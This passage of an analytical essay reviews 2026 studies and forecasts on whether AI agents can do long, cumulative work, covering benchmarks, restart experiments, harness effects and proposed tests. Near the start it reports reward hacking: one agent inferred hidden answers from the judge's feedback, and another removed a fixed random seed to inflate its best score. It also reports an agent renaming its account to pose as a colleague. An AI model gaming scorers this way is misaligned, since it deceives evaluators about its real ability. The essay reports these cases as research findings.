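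This is cumulative in a modest sense, since the later repairs all needed a working analysis to repair. But the agent mostly built up calibration. Two of the five parts still scored below 45 at the end, and Zhu and colleagues say that the agent's tuning and searching did not replace a coherent method for processing the signal. The agent also had a judge that would score a new version every two minutes. The lidar engineer described earlier had nothing like this while he was forming his concepts, and could not have tried 224 versions of an idea to see which scored best.

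An agent that gets frequent feedback can also learn about the judge instead of the task. While Zhu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent working on a fluid-dynamics problem used more than 400 submissions to deduce the hidden answers from the errors the judge reported. It got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best attempt that modelled the physics got 0.165. Another agent, playing the game NetHack, removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, and its best score was 1,501 compared with an average of 484. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks and restricted the feedback.

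The NetHack case also shows a weakness of counting only the best score so far. That score can never fall, so an agent that breaks its program after a good submission keeps the good score, whereas people in a real project have to use the latest version.

Agents often receive useful feedback and ignore it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against it appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. One agent in the paper needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent its last 81 turns waiting for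 a reply. This kind of failure would be especially damaging in cumulative work.

### One long run or six fresh starts

To separate learning from luck, Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, each allowing 12 hours per task. In one, the model worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts from scratch, and only the best one counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the fresh attempts averaged 36.1.

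This comparison is the part of the study that bears most directly on whether models can do cumulative work. Even with six chances at a good result, the fresh attempts scored almost seven points lower, so something from the earlier hours must have helped in the later ones. It may have been the half-finished program rather than understanding, since a fresh attempt loses both. Someone who has to rewrite the same code every two hours will fall behind even if she remembers everything she learned.

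Another of their experiments helps separate the two. On 14 tasks, they used a harness that regularly clears the context window and has the agent resume from its files, like the one at Salesforce. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points with this harness and 42.6 in one continuing session. GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. The differences were small and varied a lot between tasks, but losing the conversation did no visible harm on average. The files seem to have held most of what was worth keeping for these tasks.

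In a comparison on 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, even though it could keep files in both cases. The lead shrank slightly, from 5.8 points after two hours to 4.4 after twelve. This suggests that much of the benefit came from something immediate, such as seeing more of the code at once, since one would expect the lead to grow if the larger window mainly helped the agent build up an understanding of the project.

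### When starting again works better

Other researchers have found that the advantage of continuing depends on how long the agent has already worked. Restarting after a short run is usually a waste. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), coding agents with a limit of 75,000 or 100,000 tokens solved fewer problems at a higher average cost in 111 of 112 configurations when the harness stopped them after 20,000 tokens and started again. The restarted agents had to find their way around the code again with less of the budget left.

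The result changes with much larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares ways of splitting a budget of up to 100 million tokens into sessions. One long session did best when the budget was small, but at 100 million tokens, three sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. They led the single session by 264 points on the Elo scale, a chess rating system, which equates to winning about 82% of the time.

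*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent check of EdgeBench, since it takes five of its 12 tasks from EdgeBench. It used Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. On one of those five tasks, the model's average score rose only from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two separate 6-hour attempts did better than one 12-hour attempt, with the same total computing time.

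EdgeBench did not test that alternative for Opus 4.8, but its published averages allow a rough estimate. The model scored 48.1 after 6 hours and 51.3 after 12. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the better of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. The better of two 6-hour runs would therefore beat one 12-hour run on average if the standard deviation were above about 5.7 points. Qwen's was higher on four of the five EdgeBench tasks, although stronger models tend to vary less. So the seven-point advantage over six short attempts doesn't show that a continuous run is the best use of 12 hours.

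In robotics, however, *SEAR* (2026) recommends running several full-length sessions, if there is enough computing power, rather than splitting one budget into short ones. If an agent needs most of a session to get its first success, a shorter attempt may produce nothing. This may often be true of tasks with many stages, since an agent that stops at stage four of ten has no result to compare with those of other agents.

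People seem to slow down less than agents do. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of long programming contests in which agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving. They point out that the human curve may be only the early part of a longer S-shape, in which case people would level off later. Still, if an agent's understanding of a project kept deepening, it should gain more from its twelfth hour of work than a new agent would gain from starting over. Measurements at large budgets mostly show the reverse.

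### Why long sessions stall

Agents may level off because they have reached the limit of their ability, which only a better model would fix, or because of the long session itself, which a better harness might fix. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, found strong signs that the session is the problem. In one system they studied, each agent kept a single conversation going and resumed it after every interruption. On a task to speed up code for a graphics processor, the last improvement came 231 million tokens into the billion that the agents used. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the last 1,500 sessions they ran no tools. Restarting them did not help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

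Zhang and colleagues built a harness in which no agent keeps its conversation history. The harness stores every candidate program with its measured result. One agent reads a summary of these results and assigns experiments. Other agents carry them out, each starting every trial with only its assignment, its current program and the latest feedback. The harness got the best final result on every task they tried. On one task, with GPT-5.5, it reached the strongest rival's final result with 93% fewer tokens. Most of the other comparisons used a single run per method because long runs are expensive.

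Results on the four software tasks in that study also show how short tests can mislead. On all four, the new harness was behind the strongest rival at a quarter of the budget but ahead at the end.

Sharing notes between agents also helps. Wang and colleagues let teams of ten agents post their findings to a common forum, with no manager and no assigned roles. On the task where Qwen had stalled, a team averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. The gain was largest on a task that requires a long computer-checked proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

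These results support the view that written records can preserve much of what builds up over a long project. A large proof is a fairly deep task, and agents got much further on it when they could read one another's notes. But in all these experiments a program could score every attempt, so an agent could see which notes led to better results without understanding why.

### Tasks with bottlenecks

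Zhu and colleagues also explain their curve by modelling a task as a network of small units of score. Each unit the agent has unlocked helps it unlock others, much as a program that runs makes it possible to look for bugs. If every unlocked unit helps with every locked one to about the same degree, the speed of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share already unlocked. Progress is then slow at first, because there is little to build on, fastest in the middle, and slow again when little remains. They measure this speed against the logarithm of time because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching.

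Suppose a task has ten units and the agent has unlocked five. In a fully connected network, each of the five can help with each of the other five, which makes 25 useful links. If the units form a chain in which each can be unlocked only from the one before, there is just one useful link, from the fifth unit to the sixth. The number is the same when the agent has unlocked two units or eight. A chain's progress therefore doesn't speed up in the middle of the task, and a single difficult unit can block all the units after it.

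Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their law may fail for tasks with persistent bottlenecks or "prerequisite chains". They would expect such tasks to show delayed starts, long plateaus or several separate rises. Dependency depth measures these chains, so the explanation doesn't cover the tasks that critics of the extrapolation care about most. EdgeBench may still contain such tasks even though the law fits the average well. If some are stuck for two hours and others for nine, their plateaus can disappear in an average over 134 tasks.

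### Newer models learn faster

EdgeBench also compares generations of models. A newer model may score higher only because it knew more at the start, so Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which models had similar first-attempt scores, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. This gain rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026), doubling about every 74 days. A line through the two best models at each date gives a slower rate, about one doubling every three months.

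A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on the best score so far, so these models seem to have made better use of each piece of feedback. Their results did not come only from submitting more often.

This is good evidence for the forecasters. Learning from feedback during a task is much closer to cumulative work than answering a question is, and agents have improved at it about as fast as METR's time horizons have grown. The lag between the two kinds of task may therefore be roughly constant, at least for learning over a couple of hours.

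The comparison has limits. Two models with equal first scores may not have equal knowledge, because even if both fail at first, the newer one may know from its training which method to try second. The trend also covers less than eight months and can't continue for long in its present form, because the scale stops at 100 and a model that gains 50 points in two hours can't double that. Newer models may also improve faster at the start but level off at the same score. To learn whether models are getting better at the later stages, researchers would have to compare the gains in hours 10 to 12, or in week three, across generations.

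### Lessons from one task to the next

Continual Learning Bench tests whether a model improves with experience by giving it a series of related tasks and comparing its results with and without the experience from earlier ones. According to Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, it covers areas such as software engineering, database queries, forecasting the spread of disease and strategic games. Zhu and colleagues note that its sequences are synthetic and divided into separate subtasks, while an EdgeBench task is one continuous problem whose later feedback depends on the agent's earlier actions.

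Qin and colleagues did a similar comparison for machine-learning research. Five agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, worked through series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes per problem. In one series, the equations became simpler after a suitable change of variables, so an agent that noticed this could use it again. One problem broke the pattern, to test whether agents would check before applying the same approach. Each agent did every series twice, once keeping its session and files throughout and once starting afresh for each problem.

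Experience gave the agents a large early lead that had nearly disappeared by the deadline. A quarter of the way through the time for a problem, the experienced agents were ahead by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. At the deadline they were ahead by an average of 1.2 points, and only two of the five had a lead. Giving agents only their written insights from earlier problems changed how they began and what they tried, but did not consistently improve the final result. Qin and colleagues conclude that retaining experience and using it well are separate abilities.

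A short test may understate how much experience helps. Each problem was self-contained, so an agent without any history could find a good solution in half an hour, which may have left little room for an experienced one to do better. On the artificial series, where the researchers had built in a recurring structure, four of the five agents had a larger advantage on every later problem than on the first, as one would expect if experience accumulates. However, all but one of the agents did each comparison only once.

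For forecasting, the design of these tests matters more than their scores. If an agent can solve every problem in a series without having worked on the earlier ones, the series can show that experience saves time, but not whether a model could do work that requires experience. The ten-year-old billing program requires it, since a newcomer would not catch up by the deadline when some of what she needs to know is not in the code or the brief.

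### New rules and two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to that. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, then apply the rules in later levels that build on them. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

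That last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats models from all companies the same way. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The weights were the same, so the extra 37 points came from how the system handled what the model had already seen and done.

A player might discover on the first level that touching a red tile reverses the controls. If that discovery has dropped out of the context window by the fourth level, the player will fail there, even though it was able to work out the rule. A harness that preserves the discovery fixes the problem without making the model better at discovering things. The gap between the two scores therefore suggests that many of Astra's failures in the Standard harness were failures to retain or retrieve what it had learned. That is the most natural reading,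 but the second harness may have helped in other ways, for instance by leaving the model more room to reason. Researchers would have to switch its features off one at a time to find out.

The result counts against the strongest claims about fixed weights. The foundation keeps its scoring games private, so Astra is unlikely to have seen their rules in training, yet it learned them and built on them within a session. But the rules of a small game can probably be written on a page, and many of them may combine familiar ideas in new ways. Byrnes could accept the result and still expect the same system to fail with a textbook's worth of interlocking concepts. In *CL-bench*, models did much worse on invented mathematics than on invented laws, which gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

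Having two scores also makes it harder to extrapolate a trend. According to Chen and colleagues, one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems is working out how much ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness made a bigger difference on a single day than the four months between Opus 4.6's score and Opus 5's. A company that wants to hand over a project can use whichever combination of model and harness works best, but a forecaster who wants to know how fast the models themselves are getting better at learning has to hold the harness fixed. The resulting curve may understate what people can already do with the models.

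## Tests that would separate the two positions

By late 2026 forecasters could cite the Salesforce campaign and the port of Bun, while critics could cite the two research projects in which the original authors rejected the agents' work. A single case of either kind should change few minds. Suppose forecasters give an agent a 30% chance of finishing a kind of month-long project and critics give it 10%. If one agent tries once and succeeds, the odds that the forecasters are right triple. But if a company tries 20 such projects and announces only a success, the announcement barely changes those odds, because the chance of at least one success is 99.9% on the forecasters' figure and 88% on the critics'. A single failure is also weak evidence, since the forecasters gave it a 70% chance and the critics 90%.

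Such cases also rarely show why an agent succeeded or failed. The project may have been shallower than it looked, or the harness may have lost a file. A more useful test would set the list of projects beforehand, count every attempt and change one thing at a time.

### Tasks that differ only in depth

The most direct test would use pairs of tasks that take a skilled person equally long, come with equally precise instructions and are equally easy to check, but differ in dependency depth. Researchers would give each new generation of models pairs of several lengths, say 2, 8, 32 and 128 hours, to estimate separate horizons for shallow and deep tasks. With pairs of only one length, the gap in success rates would shrink as models approached 100% on the shallow tasks, even if the underlying abilities were not converging.

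If gains come from a general ability, the ratio of the horizon on self-contained tasks to the horizon on cumulative work should stay about the same, or shrink once developers train on deeper tasks. Critics expect the ratio to grow, either because the cumulative horizon rises more slowly or because it reaches a ceiling. Distinguishing between these two explanations would require measurements over several generations of models.

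*Alien Biology* proposes a way to produce such pairs. A program generates an imaginary ecosystem with its own molecules, organs and organisms. The agent never sees the code, but it can take measurements, intervene (by heating a tissue, for example) and attempt a task such as curing a disease. The tester can add levels, from molecule to cell to organ, while keeping the number of parts the same. One world might contain 20 unrelated deficiencies, while another contains a single disease whose cause the agent can understand only after working out how the cell functions and then how the organ does. The health of the population could be the score in both. *Alien Biology* hypothesizes that current systems cannot keep building new concepts on ones they formed earlier in the same task. Steady success in the deeper worlds would refute this hypothesis.

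Outside invented worlds, researchers would need another way to measure depth. Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast described earlier and now works at METR, passes on a colleague's suggestion in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). The colleague proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. By that measure, the 64 unrelated bugs take one hour, while learning the branch of mathematics takes as long as it would for one person. This measure would identify most shallow tasks, but it would overrate the depth of tasks that are merely hard to divide, like writing code for a graphics processor.

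The main confounder is that mistakes do more damage in deep tasks, where an early one might ruin every later stage even if no stage required a new concept. Researchers could control for this with a third set of tasks that had the same number of stages but in which each stage passed only a number to the next, as in the chained mathematics problems. If models still did worse on the deep tasks than on these, ordinary mistakes would be a less likely explanation.

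### Replacing the worker halfway

Researchers could easily turn Byrnes's thought experiment about Alice and Bob into a real one. An agent works on a project until a randomly chosen moment, when a fresh copy of the same model takes over with only the notes and the unfinished work. Other runs continue without interruption. Human workers do the same projects under the same two conditions, and the researchers compare how much each replacement delays the work or lowers its quality. The projects, the tools and the time allowed for note-taking stay the same.

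If notes can hold what a model has learned from a project, replacing the model should set the work back only a little, even in deep projects. But a small setback would also fit the critics' view, because a model that had formed no understanding of the project would have none to lose. The test therefore has to compare progress as well as losses. If replacing the human causes a large setback, replacing the model causes a small one, and the model still keeps pace with the uninterrupted human, then the notes do hold what the model learned. If the model falls further behind her every week, it probably wasn't learning much.

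A more informative test would have a model take over from a human's notes and a human take over from a model's. If both the model and the human did well with the human's notes and badly with the model's, the weakness would lie in what the model wrote down. However, a fresh start can help an agent whose long session has stalled, which would hide some of the loss from the handover. Handing over at several times would show how much this mattered.

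Cotra doubts that records can completely replace a wider view of a project. She considers an extreme possibility: agents that can do 80-hour tasks make continuous progress on projects of any size, with manager agents assigning the pieces. She takes this seriously because year-long software projects usually split into parts that take a few weeks. But she suspects that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers with no overall picture might itself take two months. She points out that agents are cheap and patient enough to document far more than human teams do. A replacement test that varied how much note-taking was allowed would show how much the extra documentation helps.

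### A field that the model has never seen

To run the linear algebra experiment at the scale of the best models, a developer would have to train two large models. The first would learn from text with a chosen field removed. The second would learn from text with the same amount of unrelated material removed, to show how much having less text hurts performance. A narrow, recent branch of mathematics would be a better field to remove than linear algebra, which appears throughout physics, statistics and programming.

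The developer would then put textbooks on the missing field in the context window of one copy of the first model and train the weights of another copy on them. Each question would depend on between one and ten new concepts. Byrnes's argument implies that the copy with the books in its context would do tolerably well on questions that need only a few new concepts and fail on those that need more, while the retrained copy would continue to do well. His opponents would expect models with the books in context to handle more new concepts before failing as they improved and had more time to reason in writing.

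Leaked text could ruin the experiment, since a few stray lecture notes might be enough to introduce the concepts. The retrained model might also do better just because it saw the material thousands of times, so the other model should get a comparable amount of computation for reading, practising and taking notes. The greatest obstacle is that a company would have to spend as much as a leading model costs to build one it had deliberately made worse.

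Invented worlds would need far fewer resources and could not leak answers, but they are a weaker test of this claim. *Alien Biology* takes its patterns, such as feedback cycles, from real biology and assumes that models already know how biologists reason, so Byrnes could attribute success to recombining familiar ideas.

### Long runs against fresh starts

EdgeBench compared one 12-hour run with six two-hour attempts for a single model. Repeating this with longer runs and several generations of models would show whether later hours are becoming more useful. Researchers could look for the run length at which two half-length attempts do as well as one continuous run, keeping total computation, tasks and harness fixed.

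Forecasters should expect the crossover to come later as horizons grow, perhaps moving from 12 hours to 48 over two generations of models. If critics are right, newer models would score higher in the early hours, but the crossover would stay near the point where the work began to depend on concepts developed earlier in the task. Choosing the better of two attempts also rewards luck, so researchers would have to run the same comparison with people. They should also score the final version of the work, not the best version so far.

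Epoch AI suggests a related test in which models play many rounds of a strategy game in sequence, because people get better at a game as they replay it. In May 2026 it judged the evidence on whether models can improve this way to be negative but surprisingly patchy.

In *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra scored her forecasts for two games. She had given about an 80% chance that a model would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. She had given about a 20% chance that a model would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at the card game Slay the Spire 2. Models would have had less to memorise for this game than for its predecessor. By mid-August, agents in a harness built for the game had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty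 and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

Critics would expect models to do better at the familiar game. But one game was also held to a child's standard and the other to an expert's, and Cotra notes that the card-playing agents probably had less practice than the forecast allowed. Epoch AI's design would remove this ambiguity by recording the win rate after every few rounds.

### Forecasts registered before the results

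Both sides can explain almost any result afterwards, so they should estimate each project's probability of success beforehand. The list would include shallow and deep projects that each take weeks, with the same limits on money and human help. Suppose forecasters give ten deep projects a 70% chance each and critics give them 20%. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the results (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. If six projects succeed, the forecasters score 0.25 and the critics 0.40. If three succeed, the forecasters score 0.37 and the critics 0.22.

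The choice of projects could bias the result. Cotra picked her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that this also made them disproportionately easy for AI systems. Any list limited to projects with exact success criteria would have the same bias. She also found some forecasts hard to score even with criteria. She had given about a 20% chance that a model would write, from scratch, a paper publishable at a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves.

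Epoch AI recommends using judges who already evaluate people's work, such as the official judges at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An agent could submit a paper to a machine-learning conference or an article to a law review. If the judges didn't know which submissions came from agents, the test could include hard-to-grade work without leaving the judgment to either side.

### How many tasks would be enough

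Five long, deep tasks are too few to show whether cumulative ability merely lags or has reached a ceiling. If an agent completes three of the five, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 23% to 88%. Suppose the next generation's true rate will be 80% if cumulative ability is lagging and will stay at 60% if it has reached a ceiling. A model with a true rate of 80% would complete three or fewer of the five tasks 26% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would complete four or five of them 34% of the time.

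| Tasks completed | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |

Researchers would need about 80 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 60% to 80% at the 5% significance level, or fewer if they gave both models the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original METR suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours.

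Repeating the same few tasks adds limited information. Ten attempts at each of five tasks produce 50 results, but if half of the variation comes from differences between the tasks, those results are worth only about nine independent ones. Results also depend on how success is defined. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably.

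### Other obstacles

Eighty month-long tasks of 160 hours each would take one person 12,800 hours to attempt once. That is more than six working years and about five times the human working time in METR's original study. Matching every deep task with a shallow one would double the total. In replies to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR staff said that even the incomplete set of human times for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years. One staff member expected the difficulty of making and timing tasks to grow exponentially with length, and added that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. That is a drawback for METR's trend, but a test of cumulative work needs such tasks.

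Human completion times are also less informative when most people fail. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed before him, so calling the proof a seven-year task for mathematicians would be misleading. A test with deep projects should report how many people succeeded as well as how long they took.

Models may master a test before researchers finish building it. METR staff said that MirrorCode seemed to have become partly saturated during its development. Preparing a set of long tasks might take a year. If horizons double every four months, they will grow eightfold in that time, so the set should include tasks well beyond what current models can do.

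Developers may also train on tasks that resemble the test. A test based on an invented biology can generate new worlds indefinitely, but a company could build a similar generator and train on millions of its worlds. Researchers would therefore need a second kind of world, perhaps an invented economy, to see whether the improvement carried over. Long tasks also give an agent more time to find ways to cheat the scorer, and GPT-5.6 Sol's three very different horizons show how much the result depends on how cheating is scored. Researchers should put their rule for scoring cheating in writing before anyone sees the results.

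Harnesses also change between model generations. METR compared its own harness with Claude Code and Codex, the coding harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference on its tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, however, changing the harness added 37 points, so the effect may be larger where a model has to retain what it discovers. Researchers could run each generation in an old harness that never changes, to track the models themselves, and again in the best harness available, to track what customers can buy.

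### What would change people's minds, and what has

Some sceptics have named results that would change their minds. Ruthenis first named a model inventing a new field of science. The forecaster he was debating objected that by then it would be too late to matter. Ruthenis then proposed a more measurable result, a model that could solve ever harder research problems as it was given more time to think in sequence. The model would have to gain much more from this extra time than from running many attempts in parallel, and it should need hardly any more human attention as the problems got harder.

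Agents have not clearly met that standard. In several long-run experiments, splitting a large budget into separate attempts worked better than one continuing session. The other forecaster proposed a milestone in which an agent carries out a research agenda from written documents, with one 20-minute conversation a day, and returns with the results. The Salesforce campaign looks similar, but its agent was reproducing a published result. Ruthenis had said in advance that this milestone might not fully convince him, because a model could meet it and still have a fixed limit.

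A reader of *A Bear Case* complained that the observations Ruthenis would accept amounted to AGI itself. Another defended him, arguing that easier tests have repeatedly turned out not to require general intelligence. People once thought that chess required it, for example. But the defender accepted that a sceptic who trusts only the final tests may get no warning before models pass them.

Ruthenis also made predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. He expected models trained with reinforcement learning to become reliable in some fixed environments and to "reliably fall flat on their faces" outside them. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against that prediction. His forecast that the current approach will not produce broadly capable agents by the 2030s remains open.

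Another sceptic bet that METR's horizons would level off before 8 hours. He lost when METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and said he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though METR's measurement was not his main reason. The bet fairly tested whether the trend would continue, but it didn't test the critics' argument about cumulative work, which allows horizons on self-contained tasks to grow without limit.

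Some forecasts have instead been too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After the February result for Opus 4.6, she concluded that this was much too low and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in early September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put the best horizon at about 85 hours by the end of December, which is far above her first forecast but a little below her second.

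Progress on her broader set of forecasts was uneven. By mid-August, mathematics was well ahead of her expectations, with several systems achieving perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, while logistics was roughly on schedule. She had given an 80% chance that an agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, and was unsure whether one could do so yet. She had given a 20% chance for a wedding for 100, and judged agents to be very far from organising one. Organising a wedding is not especially deep work, but the plans affect one another and change whenever a supplier or guest replies. Overall, Planned Obsolescence estimates that models were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

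Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a bolder forecast about a narrower kind of work. It predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have a horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%, on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Both predictions could come true without contradicting the critics, because they exclude tasks that depend on new ideas.

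Anthropic's forecast is harder for critics to reconcile with their position. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work autonomously on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned this into a more precise claim and put its probability at about 6%. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also said what it expected to happen along the way. Without intermediate predictions, it is hard to tell before the deadline whether a forecast is on course.
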